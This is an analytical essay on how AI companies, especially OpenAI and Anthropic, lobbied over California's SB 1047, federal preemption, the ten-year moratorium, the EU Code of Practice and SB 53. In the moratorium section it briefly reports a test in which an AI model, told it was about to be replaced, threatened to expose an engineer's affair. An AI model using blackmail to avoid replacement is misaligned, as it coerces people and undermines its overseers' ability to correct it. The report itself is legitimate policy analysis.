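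Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. It also had to write a safety and security protocol. Several companies had already published similar documents, called safety frameworks, which say how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. The developer chose the contents of the protocol, but had to make them specific enough for an outsider to check whether it had complied. The public would see a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

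Opponents called the shutdown requirement a kill switch. The requirement covered only training runs and copies under the developer's control, so a company that had published a model did not have to be able to disable copies on other people's computers.

The bill required developers to test whether a covered model could cause critical harm before releasing it, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026 they had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. They also had to tell the attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Employees could tell the state about an unreasonable risk of critical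 harm without retaliation, even if their employer had broken no law. The same protection covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. A large developer might gain more than $10 million from releasing a model a few weeks before a rival, so the first fine might not have deterred it. Damages, or a court order to withdraw the model, could have cost much more.

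Under one clause, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered whether its protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. This bears on the worry that careless firms undercut careful ones, because a firm that saved money by doing less than its rivals would have had a weaker defence if something went wrong.

### The earlier text and the August amendments

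The bill had originally been stricter. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, described the bill's central idea as a "positive safety determination", a developer's reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. In a March letter, a coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to make this determination before training, when there was no model to test (CalChamber, 2024).

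By June that requirement was gone, but the state's role was still large. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. A new Frontier Model Division would review the companies' certifications, accredit auditors and advise the attorney general on violations. From 2028 a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The June text also included a provision that had little to do with catastrophes, requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices.

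In mid-August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with major amendments. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases, and removed the Frontier Model Division and the pricing rules. Audits would start two years earlier, but an auditor could no longer delay a release by refusing a certificate.

The largest change was to enforcement before harm occurred. Under the June text, the attorney general could have sought a fine as soon as a company trained a covered model without writing a protocol. Under the final text, the state could fine the company only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to order the company to write the protocol, but a company that waited for the order risked much less than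 it would have under the June text.

### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

On 21 August, a week before the Assembly's final vote, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. He made three main objections (OpenAI, 2024).

Kwon's first objection was that the bill dealt with national security. He argued that federal agencies had the expertise to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and that states competing with them for a small pool of specialists would leave everyone worse protected. This was his best argument, but the bill already relied on federal knowledge. It required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the state's audit rules had to be consistent with that guidance. The argument also doesn't explain why a state shouldn't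 protect whistleblowers or require a company to publish its safety rules. Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that testing models for catastrophic capabilities could only strengthen national security. He cited the support of Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes.

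Kwon also warned of a patchwork of state laws, which he thought would hinder innovation and weaken the country's position against China. A company that offers the same model in every state has good reason to want one set of rules. However, California would have been the first state with a law of this kind, so Kwon was predicting a patchwork that did not yet exist. The bill also stated that it would not apply where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have overridden it by passing a national standard that preempted state law.

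The third objection was that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Kwon gave no evidence for this, but he quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. Wiener called the argument tired and said the industry had predicted an exodus over California's data privacy law that never happened. Moving their headquarters would not exempt companies from the bill, because it applied to those that did business in California wherever they were based.

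That answers the concern about companies moving, but not the one about companies withholding models. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren gave the example of Meta, which had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of European rules. A company could have done the same in California, though it would have lost its customers there.

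Wiener's main complaint was that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". This is nearly accurate. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the planned Board of Frontier Models, but only to argue that the federal government should handle such matters. He did not dispute a threshold, a test or a deadline, or propose any amendments. But Wiener went too far when he took this silence as a sign that OpenAI found the core provisions reasonable and workable, since a company that thinks a state shouldn't regulate a subject at all has no particular need to discuss the details.

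Wiener also said that the bill required large laboratories to do what they had already committed to do. This was true of testing. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models before release, and in May 2024 sixteen companies had committed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. But none of these promises gave an attorney general access to internal documents or carried a penalty for breaking it. The bill's main benefit to the public, and its main burden on the companies, was that it would have made voluntary commitments legally binding.

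### Did OpenAI oppose the bill because it was a state bill?

OpenAI had some grounds for saying so. Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, so the company did not invent its preference for federal rules to defeat it. Wiener himself agreed that Congress would ideally regulate AI.

Congress was not about to legislate. Wiener doubted that it would act, and Anthropic told Newsom the same day that it feared Congress would not act in time. Two years later, Ropes & Gray still found no significant federal AI legislation. In practice, defeating SB 1047 in 2024 left California without binding safety rules for frontier models, as OpenAI could have foreseen.

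The federal bills that Kwon named would not, as he described them, have required OpenAI to test a model or let in an auditor. He wrote that lawmakers had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that OpenAI supported. By his account, the Future of AI Innovation Act would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train workers and students. He also pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five months later.

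A company that mainly wanted a strong federal law could have supported SB 1047 as a stopgap, asked for a clause ending it when Congress passed an equivalent, or at least named the binding federal rules it wanted instead. Altman had named such rules in 2023, when he asked for licences, required tests and independent audits. SB 1047 offered versions of the tests and audits, with a weaker regulator and no licence, and OpenAI opposed it without asking Congress for anything comparable.

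OpenAI probably did prefer federal law, but that preference does not by itself explain its opposition to SB 1047. State laws are hard to undo once several states have them, and a company might sincerely think that waiting for a good federal law is better than living with a bad precedent. But a company that waits must accept some years without rules, which doesn't fit well with Altman's talk of urgent danger.

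### Anthropic's two letters

Of the companies whose letters are public, Anthropic spent the most time on the bill's text. On 23 July, Hank Dempsey, who ran its state and local policy, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. He said Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood but would if the committee made all the changes the company proposed (Anthropic, 2024). If the committee made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support the result.

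Dempsey agreed that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but he objected to letting the state decide in advance what precautions were adequate. He wrote that nobody yet knew the best practices. Anthropic's own safety framework was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product. A new agency with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong things, and the whole industry would be stuck with them.

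Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but could decide what was in it. If a defect in a developer's protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a terrorist or another customer had directly caused it. Dempsey compared this with how courts treat laptop manufacturers. Courts don't hold a manufacturer responsible when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent that. AI developers can train their models to refuse, so Anthropic thought they should have a duty to try.

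This table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final bill.

| Request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Fines only after harm or under an imminent threat; court orders still possible at any time |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division gone; some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
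| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in liability | Granted |
| Remove the uniform pricing rules | Granted |
| Let developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Granted, with the full version open to the attorney general |
| Set a $10 million minimum for adapted models, or 10 percent of the original cost if higher | $10 million minimum adopted |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Refused |
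| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Refused; 72 hours stayed |
| Leave contractors out of whistleblower protection | Refused |
| Remove the open-ended category of critical harm | Refused |

The final bill was weaker on fines than Anthropic's proposal in one respect. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that never published a protocol or lied about it. The final bill allowed the new fines for those violations only if they led to harm or an imminent threat, although a court order was possible and other laws against false statements still applied.

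Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day Kwon wrote to Wiener. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. Amodei wrote that the bill was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He thought companies like his could manage the burden. He was still concerned about the binding rules for auditors, the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, and several requests that legislators had refused.

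Some of Amodei's reasons resemble a level-playing-field appeal. He noted that some companies had not adopted safety frameworks, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. He wrote that Anthropic invested heavily in safety and wanted the law to "systematize and incentivize this attitude across the industry". He was asking for a rule that would bring less careful rivals up to Anthropic's standard, though he didn't say they were taking its customers.

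The letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, and news outlets interpreted it differently. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* listed Anthropic among the supporters, while Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) listed the company among the opponents.

On one reading, Anthropic made the bill workable. It put its terms in writing and dropped its objection once about half of them were met. It also accepted a kind of liability that others in the industry rejected outright. Start-ups organised by the investment firm Y Combinator, for example, argued that people who abuse AI tools should be held responsible, not the developers. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic told Newsom that waiting for Congress was a poor plan. It had promised to support the bill only if all its amendments were adopted, so it did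 not break its word.

On the other reading, Anthropic weakened the bill and then declined to support what was left. The changes it won removed the state's strongest tools for acting before a disaster. Amodei thought serious misuse might arrive in as little as one to three years and that detailed rules might make sense in two or three, so even on his own estimates the danger could come first. Until detailed rules arrived, the public would have relied largely on liability. Liability works least well for the largest disasters because, as Askell and colleagues had pointed out, a court can't collect more than a company owns. Amodei partly recognised the problem, and suggested insurance rules or private regulators as other ways to give companies strong incentives.

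The requests seem defensible. There was no agreed standard of good practice in 2024, and removing the pricing rules did not make the public less safe. Anthropic's final position is harder to defend. A company that believed catastrophic misuse was a few years away, that Congress would not act in time and that this bill would probably do more good than harm had enough reason to ask the governor to sign it. Its caution gave supporters a useful quotation, but it also let Anthropic avoid breaking openly with the rest of the industry.

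### Other companies, trade groups and employees

Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM had made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, but none supported the bill. Transformer reported in *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* that a legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. It added that every major AI company, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, either was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was. Trade group membership is weak evidence of a company's own view, as Transformer acknowledged.

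According to Local News Matters, Google wrote to lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent long letters, but The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that they said little about the whistleblower protections. Those protections would have helped outsiders learn whether a company was following its own safety rules, and they seem unlikely to have slowed research.

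Meta had the most specific complaint. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, argued in a letter quoted by *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) that the bill would make developers liable for situations they couldn't prevent, which would discourage them from publishing their models. His argument has some merit. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care over copies of their models as well as the originals, which is much harder for a company that publishes its weights. SB 1047 would therefore have burdened Meta more than OpenAI.

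When Altman asked for regulation in 2023, critics accused OpenAI of seeking rules that would hurt open-source competitors. SB 1047 would have burdened the largest of those competitors and exempted small firms below its threshold, yet OpenAI opposed it. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted regulation mainly to raise its rivals' costs. The evidence is not conclusive, because the bill would also have imposed costs on OpenAI, and the company may have judged that these outweighed any advantage over Meta.

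Trade groups and investors mostly spoke for small companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and warned that it would deter small businesses from building on open models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it would hinder investment and weaken America's lead. Few of these small companies would have spent $100 million to train a model, so the bill would not have regulated them directly. They could still have lost out if Meta had responded by publishing less. (Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, according to Transformer, so they had interests on more than one side.)

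The amendments didn't satisfy these opponents. In September a coalition of trade groups asked Newsom for a veto in a letter published as CCIA's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024). The coalition wrote that there had been "no fixing this bill" because it was broken at its core, and that the threats it addressed did not appear imminent. This view fit poorly with what leading developers were saying. Anthropic expected serious misuse within a few years, and OpenAI wrote in its own letter that it supported the bill's focus on developing frontier systems safely.

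Elon Musk was the prominent exception among company heads, endorsing the bill although his firm, xAI, was training large models and would have had to comply once its models passed the bill's threshold. His support was consistent with his years of warnings about AI, but he was also a competitor and public critic of OpenAI. He endorsed the bill only days before the final vote, and doing so carried little risk for him unless it became law.

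Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter in Support of California AI Bill* reported that staff at three companies that had opposed or criticised SB 1047 had signed a letter supporting it. Former OpenAI employees who had become whistleblowers also backed the bill. In June the Assembly's privacy committee had opened its analysis with an earlier open letter, in which current and former employees of frontier companies wrote that their firms had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories are self-selected and may not represent their colleagues. But employees who publicly contradict an employer risk their careers, so their support is more credible than most of what the companies said about regulation that year.

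| Firm | Stated position | Changes sought | Final stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported the core aims; opposed broad pre-harm enforcement and a new agency | Detailed list, about half adopted | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs; did not ask for a signature |
| OpenAI | Frontier safety belongs to the federal government | None to the text | Opposed |
| Google | Bill would make California a bad place to develop AI | Opposed unless amended | Lobbied against |
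| Meta | Liability would discourage open models | Raised concerns, chiefly about liability | Lobbied against |
| Microsoft | Sent lawmakers a long letter | Unclear | No public support; lobbied against it or belonged to groups that did |
| IBM | Fully opposed | Unclear | Opposed |
| xAI (through Musk) | Favoured the bill | None known | Supported |

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had already asked Newsom to veto it, complaining that it concentrated on hypothetical disasters and neglected present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener told The New Republic (*Risk Assessment*) that no members of Congress had lobbied against any of his other bills.

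Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". According to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

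The first reason is a fair criticism, because training cost is only a rough guide to danger. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that a threshold based on capabilities would be more accurate. But the obvious remedy, a lower threshold, would have covered the small companies that the bill's opponents said they wanted to protect. The second reason resembles IBM's "precision regulation", which would regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. That approach suits hiring or lending, but it works less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a general chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer released it for homework and email.

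Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. Legal Dive quoted him as saying that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence. His stated objections were to the bill's focus on the largest models and its neglect of context, not to the features that Anthropic had worked to remove. Both problems were already in the June text, and the August concessions did not address them. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that he would have welcomed this advice while there was still time to change the text. He also thought the governor had faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much.

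The veto message doesn't show how much the lobbying mattered. Newsom may have been persuaded by the companies and given other reasons, or he may have reached the same decision independently. The Legislature did not override the veto, and developers remained bound mainly by their own promises, which Wiener called unenforceable. Newsom convened experts to study what rules California should adopt, and their report later informed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53.

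## October 2024 to July 2025: transparency rules or relief from state laws

A month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic called on governments to write a better law. OpenAI had told Wiener that frontier safety was the federal government's responsibility, but in March 2025 it asked the federal government for protection from state laws and offered only voluntary cooperation in return. Two months later, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive opposed the ban in print, while OpenAI's executives defended its main purpose.

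### Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline

Anthropic wrote in *The case for targeted regulation*, published at the end of October 2024, that governments should act on AI within eighteen months. It based the deadline on how fast models were improving. In a year, the best score on a test of real programming problems had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent. Anthropic's testers found that models could already help with many of the tasks involved in cyberattacks. For biological and other weapons, models were still only slightly more helpful than ordinary software and the internet, but Anthropic thought the difference was growing rapidly.

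Anthropic wanted a law with three features. First, it would require companies to publish their safety frameworks and the results of risk tests for each new generation of models, and include some way to check that these statements were true. Second, it would give companies a reason to write good frameworks, because otherwise they "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". A regulator might do this by listing the dangers that a framework must address, or by setting the standards itself. Third, the rules would be simple and narrow, because Anthropic feared that people would come to associate preventing catastrophes with pointless burdens.

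Anthropic based its argument on the danger and on the fact that nobody outside a company could check whether it followed its framework. This was not quite a level-playing-field appeal, because Anthropic did not claim that careful firms were losing business. It even wrote that companies could follow policies like its own "while remaining competitive in the marketplace". If that is right, a careful firm doesn't need a rule to survive, although the public may still need one to make other firms keep their commitments. In that case, the law would also have put little burden on Anthropic.

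Anthropic preferred a federal law, which would be uniform and could draw on federal knowledge of weapons and cybersecurity, and it accepted that such a law might preempt state ones. But it doubted that Congress would move fast enough, so it wanted states to act as a backstop. It said it had been positive about SB 1047 overall, but that the bill had failed to win over "a critical mass of stakeholders". The holdouts included most of Anthropic's competitors, and a company that waits for its competitors to agree lets the least careful of them block regulation.

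In June 2026, Amodei attributed the caution of those years partly to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma is a reason to start with a law that mostly gathers information, and to pass it soon.

### OpenAI's request to the White House

After President Trump took office in January 2025, his administration invited the public to suggest policies for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, replied on 13 March and titled his first proposal "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate".

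Lehane wrote that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and that this patchwork could slow innovation and weaken America's lead. He proposed making an office in the Commerce Department, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute, the companies' single point of contact with the federal government. Companies could let the office test their models at secure federal sites. It would coordinate standards for guarding against national security risks and share tools and classified intelligence about threats. In return, companies that took part would have an easier path to government contracts. They would also get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules that "focus on frontier model security (e.g., CA SB 1047)".

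OpenAI was asking Congress to replace mandatory state duties with a federal programme that companies could join on "a purely voluntary and optional basis". The proposed programme had some value, since much of the knowledge needed to test for weapons risks is secret. But Lehane did not say how much a company would have to do to earn protection from state laws, or whether the government could delay a release if a test went badly.

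The count of 781 included AI bills of every kind, but the relief Lehane specified would have preempted only state rules on the security of frontier models, the rules that would have applied most directly to OpenAI. His one example was a bill that Newsom had already vetoed. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state law.

Level-playing-field appeals usually ask for rules that bind every competitor, but Lehane's argument from China asked for looser rules for OpenAI because American rules could not easily bind its Chinese rival. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a strong model called R1 in January, and Lehane took it as a sign that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. He listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's advantages, because American states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

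Lehane was right about enforcement. California can fine OpenAI, but it would struggle to collect from a company in Hangzhou that publishes its models for anyone to download. The federal government would have the same difficulty, so the argument counts equally against the licence that Altman proposed in 2023. The argument is also stronger the more a safety law slows a developer down, but Lehane did not estimate how much money or time OpenAI would have spent complying with SB 1047.

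He explained the new approach to Axios by saying that the administration was focusing on competitiveness and national security, and that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going". He also described a worldwide "vibe shift", with people now seeing a missed opportunity as perhaps the biggest risk. He said companies like OpenAI had become comfortable with how they were releasing their models.

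### Altman's second Senate hearing

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to the race with China if America created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous", according to the Tech Policy Press transcript.

A licence is a form of prior approval, so this answer contradicts what Altman had told senators two years earlier. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) drew the same contrast and noted that a different party was now in power. Cruz's question was loaded, and he had just cited SB 1047 as an example of the prior-approval approach, although the bill's final text required no approval. Still, Altman did not suggest that a lighter kind of licence might work.

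Some accounts overstated the reversal. An introduction to the transcript described Altman as rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quoted a summary with the same wording and asked whether OpenAI planned not to vet its models. But Cruz had asked about government approval. Altman told Senator John Hickenlooper at the same hearing that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. When Senator Brian Schatz asked if self-regulation was enough, Altman said, "No, I think some policy is good." He added that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

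Altman was vague about which policy he meant. He told Senator Cynthia Lummis that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules and that one "light touch" federal framework would be fine, but he didn't say what it should require. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), gave safety one short paragraph and proposed no rules. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that he had mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023, but acknowledged that this hearing was about the race with China.

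One of Altman's answers is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's letter against SB 1047. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards. Three said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." In August 2024 OpenAI had named the Future of AI Innovation Act among the federal bills it supported. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, that bill would have authorised NIST's AI Safety Institute to develop AI standards, and Cruz now appeared to oppose all such measures. Within nine months, Altman had become lukewarm about work that his company had cited when it argued for federal action instead of a state law. He argued that the industry should work out good standards first and let the government adopt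 them later, because a bad standard can set a technology back.

Microsoft had also changed its position. In 2023 it proposed licences for highly capable models and large data centres, but at the hearing its president, Brad Smith, agreed with Altman and warned against pre-approval requirements, "including at state levels".

Several possible reasons each explain part of OpenAI's change of position. Republicans hostile to regulation controlled Congress and the White House, so a campaign for a licensing agency would have been futile and might have lost OpenAI goodwill it needed for data centres, power and export rules. That explains why Altman would stop asking for an agency, but not why he would call one disastrous. The growing number of state bills is a good reason to want preemption, but a company could offer to accept a strong federal law in exchange. Altman's experience in Europe may also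 have influenced him, since he said long approval processes there forced OpenAI to launch products late.

Lehane gave the most substantial reason, which was that OpenAI had learned to release its models responsibly. Two more years without a catastrophe are some evidence for this. But in 2023 Altman had wanted licences because of what future models might do, and in his 2025 statement he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence during Trump's term. By his earlier reasoning, the need for a licensing agency had become more pressing. He did not explain why the danger no longer justified one.

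### The ten-year moratorium

Within days of the hearing, House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as general consumer protection, and laws that make AI easier to deploy. This was ceiling preemption with almost no federal standard, because the bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May.

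The moratorium went well beyond Lehane's proposal, which was to preempt one kind of rule for companies that cooperated with the federal government. It would have protected every company and also suspended many laws on matters such as automated hiring.

OpenAI's executives supported the moratorium's aim more than its terms. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the patchwork of state laws wasn't working and would get worse. Altman made a similar complaint on the podcast *Hard Fork* in June, though he favored some rules on the gravest risks. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, publicly disagreed and said regulation could help the field advance faster. Musk attacked the wider bill, but because of its cost.

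Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times on 5 June. He sympathised with the worry about conflicting state laws, but called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so quickly. He wrote that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave states unable to act and the country without a national policy. He described a test in which Anthropic gave its newest model an invented scenario where an engineer was about to replace it. The model threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. Amodei wanted Congress to require developers to publish how they test for such dangers and what they do about them.

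Amodei also gave a reason that came closer to a level-playing-field appeal than Anthropic's October post had. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies like Anthropic's, he wrote, but companies might have less incentive to stay open as their models became more powerful, so the law should ensure that they did. He accepted that a federal transparency standard could then supersede state laws. He objected to overriding state laws without a federal standard but would have considered it if it came with a light one, so he was not defending floor preemption.

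His article is better evidence of sincerity than a general call for regulation, because in it he opposed a specific measure that the governing party wanted and that would have saved his company money. He was not alone, however, as forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium, and several Republican senators disliked it.

In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then withdrew her support. Early on 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had lost, so not all 99 opposed the moratorium. Trump returned to the idea in an executive order that December.

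### Anthropic's July proposal

Six days after the vote, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a more detailed version of the law it wanted, which it said could work at the state, federal or international level. In March, it had told the experts Newsom convened after his veto that transparency rules could be light enough not to impede innovation. Its July proposal was light and limited the duties to the largest developers. Anthropic left the exact threshold open but gave as examples annual revenue of about $100 million, or annual spending of about $1 billion on research or capital investment.

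Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* outlines the duties in two pages. Before releasing a model, a company would have to write a safety framework, name an officer responsible for it and describe how employees could raise concerns. It would publish the framework on its website and certify that it was complying. With each new model or substantial new capability, it would publish a summary of its tests, their results and its safeguards. It could withhold trade secrets and dangerous details if it briefly said why.

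The law would prohibit companies from intentionally making false or materially misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but a company would have 30 days to correct the problem. Anthropic did not suggest an amount for the penalties. If a company can escape a fine by correcting a violation after the attorney general finds it, the expected penalty is close to zero, and the law would have to rely mostly on embarrassment to deter violations.

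Anthropic's July 2025 outline asked for less than the company had in October 2024. In October, Anthropic wanted a way to verify what companies said and warned that transparency alone would let them adopt weak practices. The July outline relied on companies to certify themselves and on employees to expose lies, and it set no standard for how good the safeguards had to be. It also left out the liability for defective protocols that Anthropic had proposed during the SB 1047 debate. Anthropic had begun its October case with cyberattacks, but the July definition of catastrophic risk left them out and covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and models that act against the intentions of their developers and users.

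The company said rigid government standards would do harm because testing methods go out of date within months. It called its proposal an interim step that would help policymakers decide whether they needed stricter rules. This is consistent with its objections to the early drafts of SB 1047. Politics probably mattered too. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) described transparency as a light-touch approach, and that was likely the most the new Congress would consider. Both companies asked for less after Trump's election than before it, though Anthropic still wanted mandatory duties for developers.

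Anthropic said that it and its main competitors already did most of what the law would require. It claimed the law would help by ensuring that companies' disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". The law would also have constrained Anthropic if it later wanted to publish less.

### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

In Europe, the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. On 10 July, the EU had published a voluntary Code of Practice explaining how developers could meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. It commits signatories to give regulators a safety framework, report serious incidents and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators.

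| Developer | What it signed | Its stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole Code | The Code advanced principles of transparency and safety that it had long supported |
| OpenAI | Whole Code | It wanted to provide capable and secure models to Europeans, and urged Europe to turn its attention to growth |
| Google | Whole Code | It hoped the Code would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but feared that the rules would slow development |
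| Microsoft | Whole Code | It welcomed the regulator's direct engagement with industry |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | It supported AI safety, but considered the other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach |
| Meta | Nothing | It said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act |

Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company welcomed binding rules, because the AI Act applied whether or not it signed. Meta, which did not sign, still had to assess and reduce the risks of its most capable models, and would have to show regulators in some other way that it had done so. The European Commission promised signatories more legal certainty and less paperwork, and said that during the first year it would treat those that had not yet fully carried out their commitments as acting in good faith. It could not fine any developer under these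 rules until August 2026. A company that disliked the Act could therefore have good reason to sign. The French developer Mistral signed a week after its chief executive had joined other business leaders in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years.

Meta's refusal is better evidence of its preferences, since it gave up these advantages to avoid the extra commitments. Its objection to the Code's scope had some merit, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but doesn't explicitly require them to involve outsiders. xAI's choice matches Musk's support for SB 1047, because the company accepted the chapter on severe risks and rejected the ones that had little to do with them.

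OpenAI's signature is more useful as evidence of what the company could tolerate. In March Lehane told the White House that state laws, some modelled on the EU's, might undermine American competitiveness and national security. In July OpenAI agreed to follow a code based on the EU law itself, with outside evaluation, incident reports and possible large fines. Europe may have been too large a market to give up. But OpenAI evidently thought it could comply and stay in business there, which Altman had doubted in 2023.

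## August to October 2025: California's SB 53

A month after the EU published its Code of Practice, OpenAI asked California to accept that code in place of the state's own rules for frontier developers. The Legislature was then debating Senate Bill 53, Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate those developers. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025 with the clearest level-playing-field appeal any of the companies had yet made. Newsom signed the bill three weeks later.

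### What SB 53 requires

The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 recommended a "trust, but verify" approach in their June 2025 report. Wiener drew on that report for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, with "a very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to "large frontier developers", which are those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

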